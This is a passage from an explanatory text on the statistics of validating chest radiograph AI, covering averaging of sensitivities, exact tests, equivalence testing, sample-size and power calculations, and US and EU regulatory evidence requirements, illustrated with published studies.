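The abstract gives an average sensitivity of 0.48, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.66. The paper's tables list each finding's sensitivity and how often the radiologist recorded it. Multiplying the two gives the number of detections. Consolidation, for example, had 30 cases and a sensitivity of 0.50, which makes 15 detections. For every finding, the number of detections calculated from the published PPV matches the number calculated from the sensitivity.

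| Calculation | Findings | Positive cases | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average in the abstract | not stated | not stated | 0.48 |
| Mean of the published sensitivities | 22 | 135 | 0.50 |
| Mean with never-reported findings as zero | 34 | 176 | 0.32 |
| Pooled, published findings only | 22 | 135 | 54/135 = 0.40 |
| Pooled, with never-reported findings | 34 | 176 | 54/176 = 0.31 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.50 is small and hard to explain, though one extra zero in the average would produce it. The gap between 0.50 and 0.32 is more serious. The radiologist recorded twelve findings that the software never reported on any radiograph, including 12 cases of hilar prominence (enlargement where the vessels and airways enter the lung), six spinal fractures and four cases of pleural thickening. The table leaves their sensitivities blank. But a sensitivity is undefined only when there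 are no positive cases, and here there were 41, all missed. Zero out of 12 is actually among the more informative results in the study, with an exact interval of 0% to 26%. (Some of these misses may reflect naming, since Miró Catalina and colleagues note that several of the software's labels differ from radiologists' usual terms.)

The blank is correct for ten other findings, including pneumothorax, because the software reported them and the radiologist never did. The system covers 75 conditions, but its average sensitivity therefore excludes pneumothorax and 40 other conditions that had no positive case in the sample.

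Of the 22 findings in the published macro-average, 13 had between one and three positive cases. Five had only one, and the software detected four of them: a spinal implant, an artificial heart valve, a thickened fissure and a case of tuberculosis. These four radiographs contribute 0.18 of the macro-average of 0.50, while the 15 detected consolidations together contribute 0.02. By the formula above, the macro-average over 135 positive cases is about as precise as a sensitivity measured on 51 cases, and the five single-case findings account for more than half of its variance.

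The reported interval doesn't use the numbers of cases. The 22 published sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.385, and the usual interval for the mean of 22 measurements with that spread is 0.33 to 0.67, almost the same width as the one in the abstract. This method treats the findings as a random sample and gives a sensitivity based on one spinal implant the same weight as one based on 30 consolidations. It also can't account for the choice of which findings to average, which changes the result by 18 points.

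The average accuracy of 0.95 is no more reassuring, because a program that never reported any of the 22 findings would average 0.98. The 0.95 includes an apparent misprint for linear atelectasis (0.70, though the counts give 0.97), and correcting it raises the average to 0.97.

### Grouping findings by anatomy

Miró Catalina and colleagues acknowledge that small counts made many of their estimates less reliable. They also grouped the findings into nine anatomical categories, which produces larger counts. The lung group has 71 positive radiographs and a sensitivity of 0.46, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.59, which is narrower than the interval for any single finding in the study. But the mediastinal group still has only one case, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.97.

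Grouping findings also hides how sensitivity varies between them. The software detected six of the nine findings in the upper abdominal group, a sensitivity of 0.67. Judging by the counts, it detected all five hiatal hernias but only one of four raised diaphragms. These numbers are too small to prove that sensitivity differs between the two findings, but 0.67 may well be inaccurate for both.

Grouping findings also hides errors, because the software gets credit for reporting any finding in the right group, even the wrong one. The lung group's sensitivity of 0.46 corresponds to 33 detections, but the separate lung findings add up to only about 24 exact matches. The blood vessel group seems to consist mainly of two findings, enlarged aorta and hardened aorta. The software matched the radiologist's exact label only once in this group, but the group's sensitivity of 0.29 on 18 radiographs corresponds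 to about five detections. Most of these were presumably enlarged aortas that the software called hardened.

For lung findings, the software can even get credit for an error. It reported nodules on 37 radiographs, but the radiologist saw none on any of them, and it missed the nodules on the three radiographs where the radiologist did see one. In most of the 37 cases, it had mistaken an areola for a nodule. If one of those 37 patients also had emphysema, the false nodule would count as a detected lung condition.

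The broadest grouping asks only whether the radiograph is abnormal. Here the software flagged 63 of 134 abnormal radiographs (47%) and left 132 of 144 normal ones unflagged (92%). For a clinic that wants to set normal radiographs aside, this is the relevant result, and it has enough cases behind it. For a claim about any particular finding it is useless. Groups seem most defensible when the testers fix them in advance and when every finding in a group leads to the same next step for the patient. (Statistical models that share information between findings are a less drastic alternative.)

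### Fisher's exact test for separate groups of patients

Comparing an AI's sensitivity at two hospitals means comparing two small sets of positive cases. Fisher's exact test is the standard method when no patient appears in both sets. It holds the total number of misses fixed and calculates how likely each split of those misses between the hospitals would be if the AI were equally sensitive at both.

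Suppose an AI detects nine of ten pneumothoraces at one hospital and five of ten at another. If its sensitivity were the same at both, the six misses would be equally likely to fall on any six of the 20 cases, and the probability of at most one falling at the first hospital would be 7.0%. Adding the equally extreme results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.14, so a gap of 40 percentage points is compatible with chance by the usual standard of 0.05. With three cases at each hospital, the test can never reach that standard, because even three out of three against zero out of three gives p = 0.10.

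### McNemar's test for two readers of the same images

When an AI and a radiologist read the same radiographs, the cases that both detect or both miss cannot show which reader is better. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the two readers are equally sensitive, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. When all n disagreements favor the same reader, the exact two-sided p-value is

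p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

If all the disagreements favor the same reader, five give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a significant result needs at least six. If one disagreement goes the other way, the better reader needs eight in its favor, and if two do, it needs ten. For a finding with five or fewer positive cases, the exact test therefore cannot show a significant difference in sensitivity, even if the AI detects all of them and the radiologist none. In the Madrid emergency study, the resident detected all ten fractures and the software gave a clear positive answer for seven, which makes three disagreements and a p-value of 0.25.

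Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version of the test is too cautious. They calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, and for 30 pairs or fewer it averaged 0.9%, far below the permitted 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. It needs five disagreements in one direction for a significant result (p = 0.031), one fewer than the exact test, which helps slightly with rare findings.

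The test works well when there are more positive cases. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance* compared its AI with one emergency physician, who read the images without clinical information. Of the 65 pneumothoraces, both detected 28, only the AI detected 31, only the physician detected five, and both missed one. The 31 to five split among the 36 cases that only one of them detected gives an exact p-value of about 0.00001.

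Researchers sometimes compare readings of the same radiographs using statistical tests designed for separate groups of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026) had an AI and two junior radiologists read the same 500 radiographs, then compared their results with chi-squared tests, which assume different patients. The choice of test can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose an AI detects 16 of 20 cases and a radiologist detects ten, all of which the AI also found. McNemar's test, which uses the six cases that only the AI found, gives p = 0.031, while Fisher's test, which ignores who found which case, gives p = 0.096.

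### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Giuliani and colleagues report a sensitivity for mediastinal widening of 100% for one radiologist and 77.8% for the AI (p = 0.134). These figures are consistent with the radiologist detecting nine of nine cases and the AI seven of nine, although another table in the paper lists 15 cases. A sample of nine could hardly have shown a significant difference, so the result is little evidence that the two performed equally well.

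Such a test is weak even when the true difference is large. Suppose that an AI truly detects 90% of cases, a radiologist truly detects 60%, and their errors are independent. With ten positive cases, the exact McNemar test has only about an 8% chance of a significant result, so the paper would usually report the difference of 30 percentage points as "not significant". *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls the usual reading, that there is no difference, a fundamental misinterpretation, because a high p-value only means that the data lack evidence of a difference.

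In equivalence testing, the testers first decide how large a difference would still be unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A non-inferiority test checks only one side, to show that the AI is not worse by more than the margin. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence* compared an AI with doctors in diagnosing esophageal cancer, using a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. The AI was right on 80.6% of 237 lesions and the doctors on 85.7%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 10.7 points worse to 0.6 points better for the AI. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends past the margin, so the study correctly concluded that it had not proved non-inferiority.

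*Artificial intelligence and pelvic fracture diagnosis on X-rays* used McNemar's test to assess non-inferiority, but that test looks for a difference and cannot establish non-inferiority. Sensitivity was 79% for the radiologists and 77% for the AI. These percentages fit 34 and 33 of 43 fractures, with confidence intervals of 64% to 90% and 61% to 88%. The AI may be just as good, but a high p-value from this test is not evidence of that, because a smaller and worse study would have been even more likely to produce one.

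*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined claims that one system beats another. It estimated how likely such claims are to be false and found that common sample sizes in medical imaging often cannot support them.

### Testing many findings

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Across 12 independent findings, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 46%, and across 30 it is up to 79%. Exact tests are very conservative when findings are rare, so they give fewer false alarms than this but also seldom detect real differences.

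Giuliani and colleagues report 120 p-values, covering nine findings and an overall result for several pairs of readers, and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. Many are below 0.001 and would probably remain significant after correction. But 15 are between 0.01 and 0.05, where chance alone would produce about five, and a reader can't tell which of the 15 reflect real differences.

The Bonferroni correction is strict for rare findings. With 30 findings, each p-value must be below 0.05/30, or 0.0017. In an exact McNemar test, that takes at least 11 disagreements, even if all are in one direction, so a difference in sensitivity cannot reach significance for a finding with only ten positive cases. The Holm method is somewhat more lenient and gives the same protection. With eight findings, it multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on, and stops at the first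 result that is not below 0.05. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance* applied it to its eight findings, and the AI's higher sensitivity remained significant for pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures, each of which had at least 65 cases.

Testers can instead name one or two findings as the main comparison and treat the rest as exploratory. This requires no extra resources, but it only works if they choose the findings before they see the results.

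### Four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria

Separate results for each hospital are useful because a pooled figure can hide a failure at one of them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an invented example in which an AI's accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61% at three hospitals, with 200 examinations from each. The pooled accuracy of 76.7% does not match the accuracy at any of them. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, but rare findings seldom allow such a comparison.

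*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested the Turkish product hChestXR on 940 adults at hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia. Every patient had a chest CT within two days of the radiograph, or within 14 days for findings that change slowly. A team at each hospital used the CT to confirm a finding and then judged whether it was visible on the radiograph. Only visible findings counted as positive cases, and a detection counted as correct only if the AI also marked the right place. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance* later tested the same product elsewhere in Turkey.

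| Finding | Detected / positive cases | Sensitivity (95% Wilson interval) | Specificity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleural effusion | 166/197 | 84% (79% to 89%) | 87% | 63% |
| Consolidation or opacity | 133/172 | 77% (71% to 83%) | 82% | 49% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 92/143 | 64% (56% to 72%) | 91% | 56% |
| Nodule or mass | 70/91 | 77% (67% to 84%) | 89% | 43% |
| Pulmonary edema | 31/42 | 74% (59% to 85%) | 95% | 43% |
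| Fracture | 29/32 | 91% (76% to 97%) | 98% | 58% |
| Pneumothorax | 19/21 | 90% (71% to 97%) | 98% | 48% |

The macro-average sensitivity is 80% and the pooled sensitivity is 77%, so the choice of average hardly matters here. Basar and colleagues conclude that the system did best on conspicuous findings, particularly pneumothorax and fracture. That is plausible, but these two findings have the fewest cases, and both of their intervals contain the whole interval for pleural effusion.

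Of the 21 pneumothoraces, 17 were among the 250 patients in Izmir, three among the 79 in Sofia, one among the 312 in Ankara and none among the 299 in Istanbul. Although the study was multicenter, its pneumothorax result is therefore close to a single-hospital result.

For each finding, Basar and colleagues give the range of sensitivities across hospitals and a p-value for the difference. For pneumothorax, they report a range of 88% to 100% and a p-value below 0.001. Two cases were missed in total, so the AI must have detected 15 of 17 in Izmir, one of one in Ankara and three of three in Sofia. The Wilson intervals for these sensitivities are 66% to 97%, 21% to 100% and 44% to 100%, respectively.

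Fisher's test assumes that the AI is equally sensitive everywhere, so the two missed cases could be any of the 210 possible pairs among the 21. Both would come from Izmir, as they did, in 136 of those pairs, or 65%. No other distribution across the hospitals is as likely, so the p-value is 1. No distribution of two misses could have given a p-value below 0.001. The most extreme ones, with both misses outside Izmir, give 0.029. A chi-squared test of the actual data gives 0.77, but it is unreliable with counts this small.

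The ranges and totals also fix the counts for the other two rare findings.

| Finding | Istanbul | Izmir | Ankara | Sofia | Reported p | Fisher's exact p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | no cases | 15/17 | 1/1 | 3/3 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| Fracture | 1/1 | 11/13 | 11/12 | 6/6 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| Pulmonary edema | 1/1 | 10/15 | 20/26 | no cases | below 0.001 | 0.62 |

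For consolidation, by contrast, the reported p-value of 0.25 seems too high. The lowest sensitivity, 43%, can only be six of 14 in Istanbul, which leaves 127 of 158 (80%) at the other three hospitals. A chi-squared test across the four hospitals then gives a p-value of at most 0.02. It isn't clear how the published p-values arose, so they aren't reliable evidence that sensitivity for the rare findings differs between hospitals, or that sensitivity for consolidation does not.

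Basar and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They warn repeatedly that the numbers at individual hospitals are too small to establish real differences, and they call the analysis underpowered for rare findings. Their caution is justified, but a reader who skims the table will see p-values "below 0.001" and remember those instead.

Even a real difference between the hospitals would be hard to interpret. Each hospital's team decided which findings were visible, so a stricter team would leave the AI with easier positive cases and a higher sensitivity. The patients also differed. Atelectasis was visible in 1.7% of them in Istanbul and 27.6% in Izmir, which suggests the hospitals order CT scans for different reasons. Differences in prevalence alone would make PPV vary. PPV for pneumothorax ranged from 0% to 100%, and in a hospital with no pneumothoraces every flag is false.

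For pneumothorax, a larger sample from one more hospital is more informative than splitting the 21 cases among four hospitals. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance*, hChestXR detected 59 of 65 cases (90.8%), compared with 19 of 21 (90.5%) in the four hospitals. The reference standards differ, because the later study counted every pneumothorax in the CT report, whether or not it was visible on the radiograph. The close match is partly luck, since the smaller study's confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%, but it makes a sensitivity far below 80% unlikely at hospitals like these.

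Specificity is much easier to compare between groups. Each of the four hospitals had between 76 and 311 radiographs without a pneumothorax, so a difference in false alarms could show up clearly even where a difference in sensitivity could not. The same applies to groups of patients. Miró Catalina and colleagues suspected that ChestEye's false nodules reflected a gender bias in its training, but they had no data on patients' sex and judged their sample too small to analyze men and women separately. It was too small to compare sensitivity, since it contained only three nodules. But there were 37 false alarms among the 275 radiographs without a nodule, which would probably have been enough to show whether they occurred mainly in women if anyone had recorded the patients' sex.

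## How many positive cases a claim needs

Ten positive cases can be enough to show that an AI is poor at detecting a finding, but a few hundred may not be enough to show that it is excellent.

Suppose an AI's true sensitivity for pneumothorax is 50%, and a tester wants to show that it is below 90%. With ten positive cases, the exact 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 90% if the AI detects six or fewer, which happens 83% of the time. Showing that an AI performs well takes more cases, because the tester has to distinguish a good AI from one that is only slightly worse.

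### A rough estimate

For a rough estimate, researchers often choose a margin of error and work backwards to the number of cases. The usual formula comes from Buderer (1996), in *Statistical Methodology*:

n = z²S(1 − S)/d².

Here n is the number of positive cases, S is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula is the Wald interval solved for n. Buderer added a step that divides n by the prevalence to give the total number of patients to recruit.

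The middle column gives the number of positive cases the formula requires at an expected sensitivity of 90%. The last column gives the number required for an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval of the same total width.

| Margin of error | Cases by Buderer's formula | Cases by the exact method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±15 points | 16 | about 21 |
| ±10 points | 35 | about 44 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 158 |
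| ±3 points | 385 | 417 |

The formula has the same faults as the Wald interval, which matter most at the top of the table. A margin of 15 points around 90% would reach 105%. With 16 cases, the nearest possible score to 90% is 14 out of 16. Its exact interval is 62% to 98%, so the lower limit is 26 points below the score. If the expected sensitivity is 100%, the formula gives a required sample of zero cases.

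Published tables give exact counts for the narrower margins. In one example, *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) gives 395 subjects for a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five points at a prevalence of 40%, which is 158 positive cases. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, on tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, also gives 158 positive cases for that margin, and 417 for a margin of three points. Such tables are worth checking before use. Another of Bujang's examples gives 135 subjects for the same sensitivity and margin at a prevalence of 70%, but that is the figure for a sensitivity of 95%. Getting 158 positive cases at that prevalence would take 226 subjects.

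The two methods also differ on real data. In *Foretell Ovary*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated a blood test for ovarian cancer. By the simple formula, 19 cancers are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 87.5% to within 15 points. The blood test detected 21 of the 24 cancers in their test set, which gives an exact interval of 67.6% to 97.3%. The average margin is just under 15 points, but the lower end is 20 points below the estimate.

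A bigger problem is that using the formula requires a guess at the sensitivity, which is what the study is meant to measure. Ezerioha, Ezeogu and Nwolisa (2026), in *Neonatal sepsis*, took an expected sensitivity of 89% from an earlier study of a blood marker for infection in newborns. With a margin of ten points, the formula gave a minimum of 38 infected babies, and the study had 55. But at the cutoff they emphasize, the marker detected 40 of the 55, or 73%. The Wald margin at that sensitivity is 12 points, wider than planned despite the 17 extra cases. A cautious planner would use the lowest plausible sensitivity. For a margin of ten points, the formula gives 62 cases at 80% sensitivity and 97 at 50%, which is the worst case.

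### A guaranteed floor

A hospital may care less about an exact estimate than about a minimum, such as a sensitivity of at least 95%. The smallest test that can support this claim is one in which the AI detects every positive case. If it detects all n cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), which first exceeds 95% at n = 59. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is stricter and requires detecting 72 out of 72.

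Each missed case raises the number of positive cases needed to support the claim. The next table gives the smallest number that puts the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity at or above each floor. The last column gives the chance that an AI with a true sensitivity of 98% would meet the 95% floor.

| Misses allowed | Floor of 80% | Floor of 90% | Floor of 95% | Chance that a 98% AI passes the 95% floor |
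| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 55% |
| 6 | 57 | 116 | 234 | 81% |

With 59 cases, the claim fails if the AI misses even one. An AI with a true sensitivity of 98%, well above the 95% floor, still has a 70% chance of missing at least one. Before seeing the results, the tester has to decide how many misses to allow. Adding cases after each miss until the lower confidence bound exceeds 95% gives the AI several chances to pass, so the probability of wrongly passing it can exceed 5%.

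### Why planning on the expected result often fails

Many studies choose a sample size just large enough for the expected result to meet the required minimum. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program for Assessing the Depth of Early Gastric Cancer*, Hirata, Hamada and colleagues (2026) expected a sensitivity of 85%, required the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to exceed 75%, and calculated that they needed at least 68 cases. With 68 cases, the AI has to detect at least 58 (85.3%) to pass. If its true sensitivity is exactly 85%, it has only a 56% chance of passing.

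The observed sensitivity falls below its expected value about half the time, so a study that must reach that value to pass will fail about that often, even if the AI is as good as its developers believe. Hirata and colleagues doubled the number of positive cases from 68 to 136, partly to make the result more robust, which raises the chance of success to about 84%. The AI then detected 124 of the 136 (91.2%), and the lower end of the interval was 85.2%. It would probably have passed with 68 cases too, but only because it did better than expected.

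### Adequate power

Power is the probability that a study succeeds when the AI really is as good as assumed. To calculate it, the tester needs a minimum acceptable sensitivity p₀ and a realistic true sensitivity p₁. The DKFZ, the German Cancer Research Center, offers an online calculator for tests of this kind, in which sensitivity and specificity must both beat their minimum values. The standard approximation for sensitivity alone is

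n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To show that sensitivity is above 80% when it is truly 90%, the top line is 1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3 = 1.036. Dividing by the difference of 0.1 and squaring gives 107.4, or 108 positive cases.

The table below gives the exact power of smaller and larger tests of the same claim. The AI passes a test if the lower end of its Clopper-Pearson interval is above 80%.

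| Positive cases | Misses allowed | Power if true sensitivity is 90% | Power if true sensitivity is 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 4 | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 11 | 70% | over 99% |
| 108 | 13 | 81% | over 99% |
| 200 | 28 | 97% | over 99% |

With 20 positive cases, an AI with a true sensitivity of 90% has only about a one-in-eight chance of showing that its sensitivity is above a floor of 80%. The number of cases needed depends heavily on the gap between the true sensitivity and the floor. With a floor of 80%, the formula gives 108 cases if the true sensitivity is 90%, and 42 if it is 95%. If the true sensitivity is 90% and the floor is 85%, it gives 363.

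Power rises and falls as cases are added, because the number of allowed misses must be a whole number. With 106 cases, the AI may miss 12, and the power is 74%. With 107, it may miss 13, and the power rises to 82%. Power then falls with each added case, to 77% at 112, until a fourteenth miss is allowed. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, warns about this sawtooth pattern in its exact sample size calculator. Flahault, Cadilhac and Thomas (2005) published exact tables in *Sample size calculation should be performed for design accuracy in diagnostic test studies* so that researchers would not have to rely on the normal approximation.

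Most products must pass on specificity as well as sensitivity. *A Seamless Design* (2025), which proposes a way to combine two kinds of diagnostic accuracy study, describes the usual rule that a study succeeds only if both measures beat their preset minimums. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, the chance of passing both is only 64%. Innolitics aims for about 95% power on each to get a 90% chance of passing both. Having to pass both matters less for a rare finding in consecutive radiographs. There are so many negatives that specificity is almost certain to pass if the AI is good enough, so the outcome depends on the positive cases.

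Claims about many findings require even more positive cases of each finding, including the rarest. Suppose a developer wants to show a sensitivity above 80% for each of 12 findings, and the true value is always 90%. If the developer plans to advertise whichever findings pass, a Bonferroni correction raises the number from 108 to 196 positive cases per finding. If the product succeeds only when all 12 pass, no correction is necessary. But for the whole study to have 80% power, the test for each finding needs about 98% power, assuming independent results, which requires 199 positive cases per finding.

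### From cases to radiographs

The radiologist in the Madrid emergency study found three pneumothoraces on 784 radiographs, a prevalence of 0.38%. At that rate, collecting 35 positive cases would require about 9,200 consecutive radiographs. For any finding, the number of radiographs required is roughly the number of positive cases needed divided by the prevalence.

| Positive cases | Radiographs at 0.38% | Radiographs at 1% | Radiographs at 5% |
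| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4,200 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 35 | 9,200 | 3,500 | 700 |
| 59 | 15,500 | 5,900 | 1,180 |
| 108 | 28,400 | 10,800 | 2,160 |
| 139 | 36,600 | 13,900 | 2,780 |
| 385 | 101,000 | 38,500 | 7,700 |

These are averages, and a set of 9,200 radiographs has only about an even chance of containing at least 35 cases. For a 90% chance, the set needs about 11,300. The prevalence is also uncertain because it comes from three cases. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 1.1%, so finding 35 cases could take from about 3,100 to 44,000 radiographs. A pilot count from report text would give a better estimate of prevalence with little effort before anyone starts labeling.

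### The matching calculation for specificity

Buderer's formula works for specificity if S is the expected specificity and n is the number of radiographs without the finding. A margin of one point at a specificity of 95% requires 1,825 negatives. The 9,200 consecutive radiographs above would include almost 9,200 negatives, enough for a margin of less than half a point.

The margin of error for specificity has to be much narrower than for sensitivity, because each percentage point of specificity affects many more patients. Among 10,000 radiographs with a prevalence of 0.38%, there are 38 pneumothoraces and 9,962 negatives. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% detects 34 of the 38 and raises 498 false alarms. If its specificity is really 94%, it raises 100 more false alarms, which is about three extra for every pneumothorax it detects.

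Ahn and colleagues calculated that 151 people without cancer are enough to estimate a specificity of 89% to within five percentage points. For a finding as rare as pneumothorax in Madrid, a range from 84% to 94% would allow about 600 to 1,600 false alarms per 10,000 radiographs. Setting the margin relative to the false-positive rate makes more sense. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, a tester needs about 9,500 negative cases.

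An enriched test set can therefore have too few negative cases even if it has plenty of positive ones. A test set of 200 pneumothoraces and 200 other radiographs gives a good estimate of sensitivity, but if the AI raises four false alarms, the exact confidence interval for specificity is 95.0% to 99.5%. Out of 10,000 ordinary radiographs, that could mean anywhere from 50 to 500 false alarms.

### Fixed minimums in published work

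Some researchers choose a round number of positive cases instead of calculating how many they need. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) compared an early neural network, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists on 420 radiographs from ChestX-ray14. They chose the images so that each of the 14 findings had at least 50 cases. They don't explain this minimum in the main text. Fifty cases are enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity but not for a strong claim.

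Rajpurkar and colleagues also counted the minimum of 50 cases using the dataset's original report-based labels, but scored the network against the majority vote of three chest radiologists. The panel's number of positive cases could be quite different. For emphysema, the network's AUC was 0.704, with a 95% interval of 0.567 to 0.833. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, 50 positive cases would give an interval of about 0.62 to 0.79, and an interval as wide as the reported one would mean only about 19. A number that low would not be surprising, since Oakden-Rayner found that just 14% of the dataset's emphysema labels were plausible. For hernia, whose labels were mostly right, the same calculation gives about 60 cases. These are rough estimates, because the study calculated its intervals with a bootstrap, but they suggest that not every finding had 50 positive cases according to the panel.

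The study classed the network as "radiologist-level" on 11 findings, and for ten of these the evidence was the lack of a significant difference in AUC. The network's AUC for fibrosis was 0.09 lower than the radiologists', with a corrected interval from 0.20 lower to 0.02 higher. Fifty cases per label gave too little precision to support a claim of equal performance.

Another round number comes from research on prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as a heart attack. In 2005, Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues recommended testing a model on at least 100 new patients with the outcome and 100 without it. They based this on simulations in which tests on smaller samples often failed to detect that a model had become inaccurate. The rule was meant for checking whether predicted risks match actual ones across the whole range, which is harder than measuring what share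 of cases an AI detects at one threshold. In 2021, Richard Riley and colleagues proposed replacing it with calculations tailored to the model and setting, because 100 patients with the outcome can be too few for one model and more than enough for another. For measuring sensitivity, 100 positive cases is a reasonable number. If an AI's sensitivity is 90%, that many cases give a margin of error of six or seven points and a 70% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 80%.

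Other studies have used different numbers, including a target of 75 cases in a Danish comparison of four commercial products. Ahn and colleagues made no formal calculation beforehand and used every eligible patient they could enroll in a fixed period. They disclose this, report the precision they achieved, and describe their results for individual cancer stages as exploratory. This seems better than justifying the number afterward, because a researcher who is free to choose the expected sensitivity and margin can use Buderer's formula to justify almost any number of cases they already have.

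### What US and European regulators require

FDA guidance on radiology AI sets no fixed minimum number of positive cases. Two documents from September 2022 cover software that marks suspicious areas on images. In the one on testing the software by itself, FDA recommends a sample large enough to support each performance claim with adequate statistical power, and confidence intervals for every measure. In the other, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), FDA asks for a statistical and clinical justification of the number of cases in studies where doctors read images with and without the software. FDA still listed this second document as final in July 2026.

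Under both documents, a study should include enough cases from important subgroups, such as small lesions, to estimate performance with a confidence interval, but a subgroup needs its own power calculation only if the company makes a specific claim about it. A company that makes several claims must plan a statistical adjustment in advance. FDA permits enrichment with positive cases but warns that it can affect the performance estimates.

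Neither document covers triage software, which moves urgent radiographs up a radiologist's reading list. Several products for pneumothorax have been cleared in this category. The federal regulation for the category, as quoted by Innolitics, requires a summary of test results with confidence intervals and separate analyses by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. It sets no maximum width for the intervals.

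In practice, companies agree to meet a floor. FDA's published summaries of triage products show the floors and the resulting counts:

| Product | Finding | Positive cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Required lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CXRDetectAI | Pleural effusion | 247 | 96.4% (93.2% to 98.3%) | above 80% |
| CXRDetectAI | Pneumothorax | 190 | 97.4% (94.0% to 99.1%) | above 80% |
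| Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage | Pleural effusion | about 355 | 89.9% (86.7% to 93.0%) | above 85% |
| EFAI PNXXR | Pneumothorax | not given | 97% (94% to 99%) | above 80% |
| BriefCase | Pneumothorax | 139 | 94.2% (89.9% to 97.8%) | not given |

The CXRDetectAI figures come from a clearance FDA (2026) issued in July. The Lunit and EFAI floors are in separate summaries compiled by Innolitics, and the Lunit count follows from the width of its interval. The BriefCase figures are from RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook chapter on regulation. The test of another product, from Annalise, included 413 pneumothoraces, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*. The known counts are all well above 108, and these companies had to cover only one or two findings.

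A floor of 80% is not very demanding with this many cases. CXRDetectAI would still have met it for pneumothorax if it had detected only 164 of the 190, a sensitivity of 86%. The same floor applied to specificity, which is a very weak requirement for a rare finding. At a prevalence of 0.38%, a product with a specificity of 80% would flag about 2,000 of every 10,000 radiographs by mistake, although a false alarm from triage software only changes the order of the reading list, which limits the harm. CXRDetectAI's specificity for pneumothorax was much higher, at 96.8%, but the test had only 649 negatives, so the interval of 95.1% to 98.0% is consistent with about 200 to 490 false alarms per 10,000 radiographs.

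The CXRDetectAI summary covers 190 pneumothoraces, but some of its subgroups contain very few. Of the 190, 167 were large and only 23 were small, although small ones are the easiest to overlook. The AI detected 21 of the 23, with a confidence interval that starts at 72%, below the lower limit for the whole group. Only two pneumothoraces were imaged on Kodak X-ray machines, and one region of the United States had a single case, with an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

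The intervals are too wide to confirm or rule out a performance deficit, although the company describes them as "sampling uncertainty rather than a performance deficit". Among Black patients, the AI detected six of seven pneumothoraces and had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.98 among white patients. The company argues that this difference is a statistical accident, partly because the AI did well on pleural effusion in the same group. It may be right, but the test set had too few Black patients to tell. There were only five effusions in that group, and detecting all five is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 48%.

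European law also leaves the number to the manufacturer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to specify and justify a level of clinical evidence that suits the device and its intended purpose. It does not set a minimum number of positive cases or a lower bound for sensitivity. For most radiograph AI, an independent certification body (a "notified body") then judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

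### A fixed minimum or a precision target

A fixed minimum number of positive cases is easy to state in advance and easy for readers to check. It also prevents researchers from making convenient assumptions about the expected sensitivity. A minimum of 50 positive cases per finding would have kept the 100% sensitivity for pneumothorax out of the Madrid abstract.

But one minimum can't suit every claim. Fifty cases are more than enough to show that an AI misses half of all fractures, but too few to show that it detects at least 95% of them. A strict minimum could also hide important failures. The software in the Catalan study missed all 12 cases of hilar prominence, and a rule against reporting results based on fewer than 50 cases would have left that out. Developers might prefer such a rule, since it would excuse them from reporting on most rare findings.

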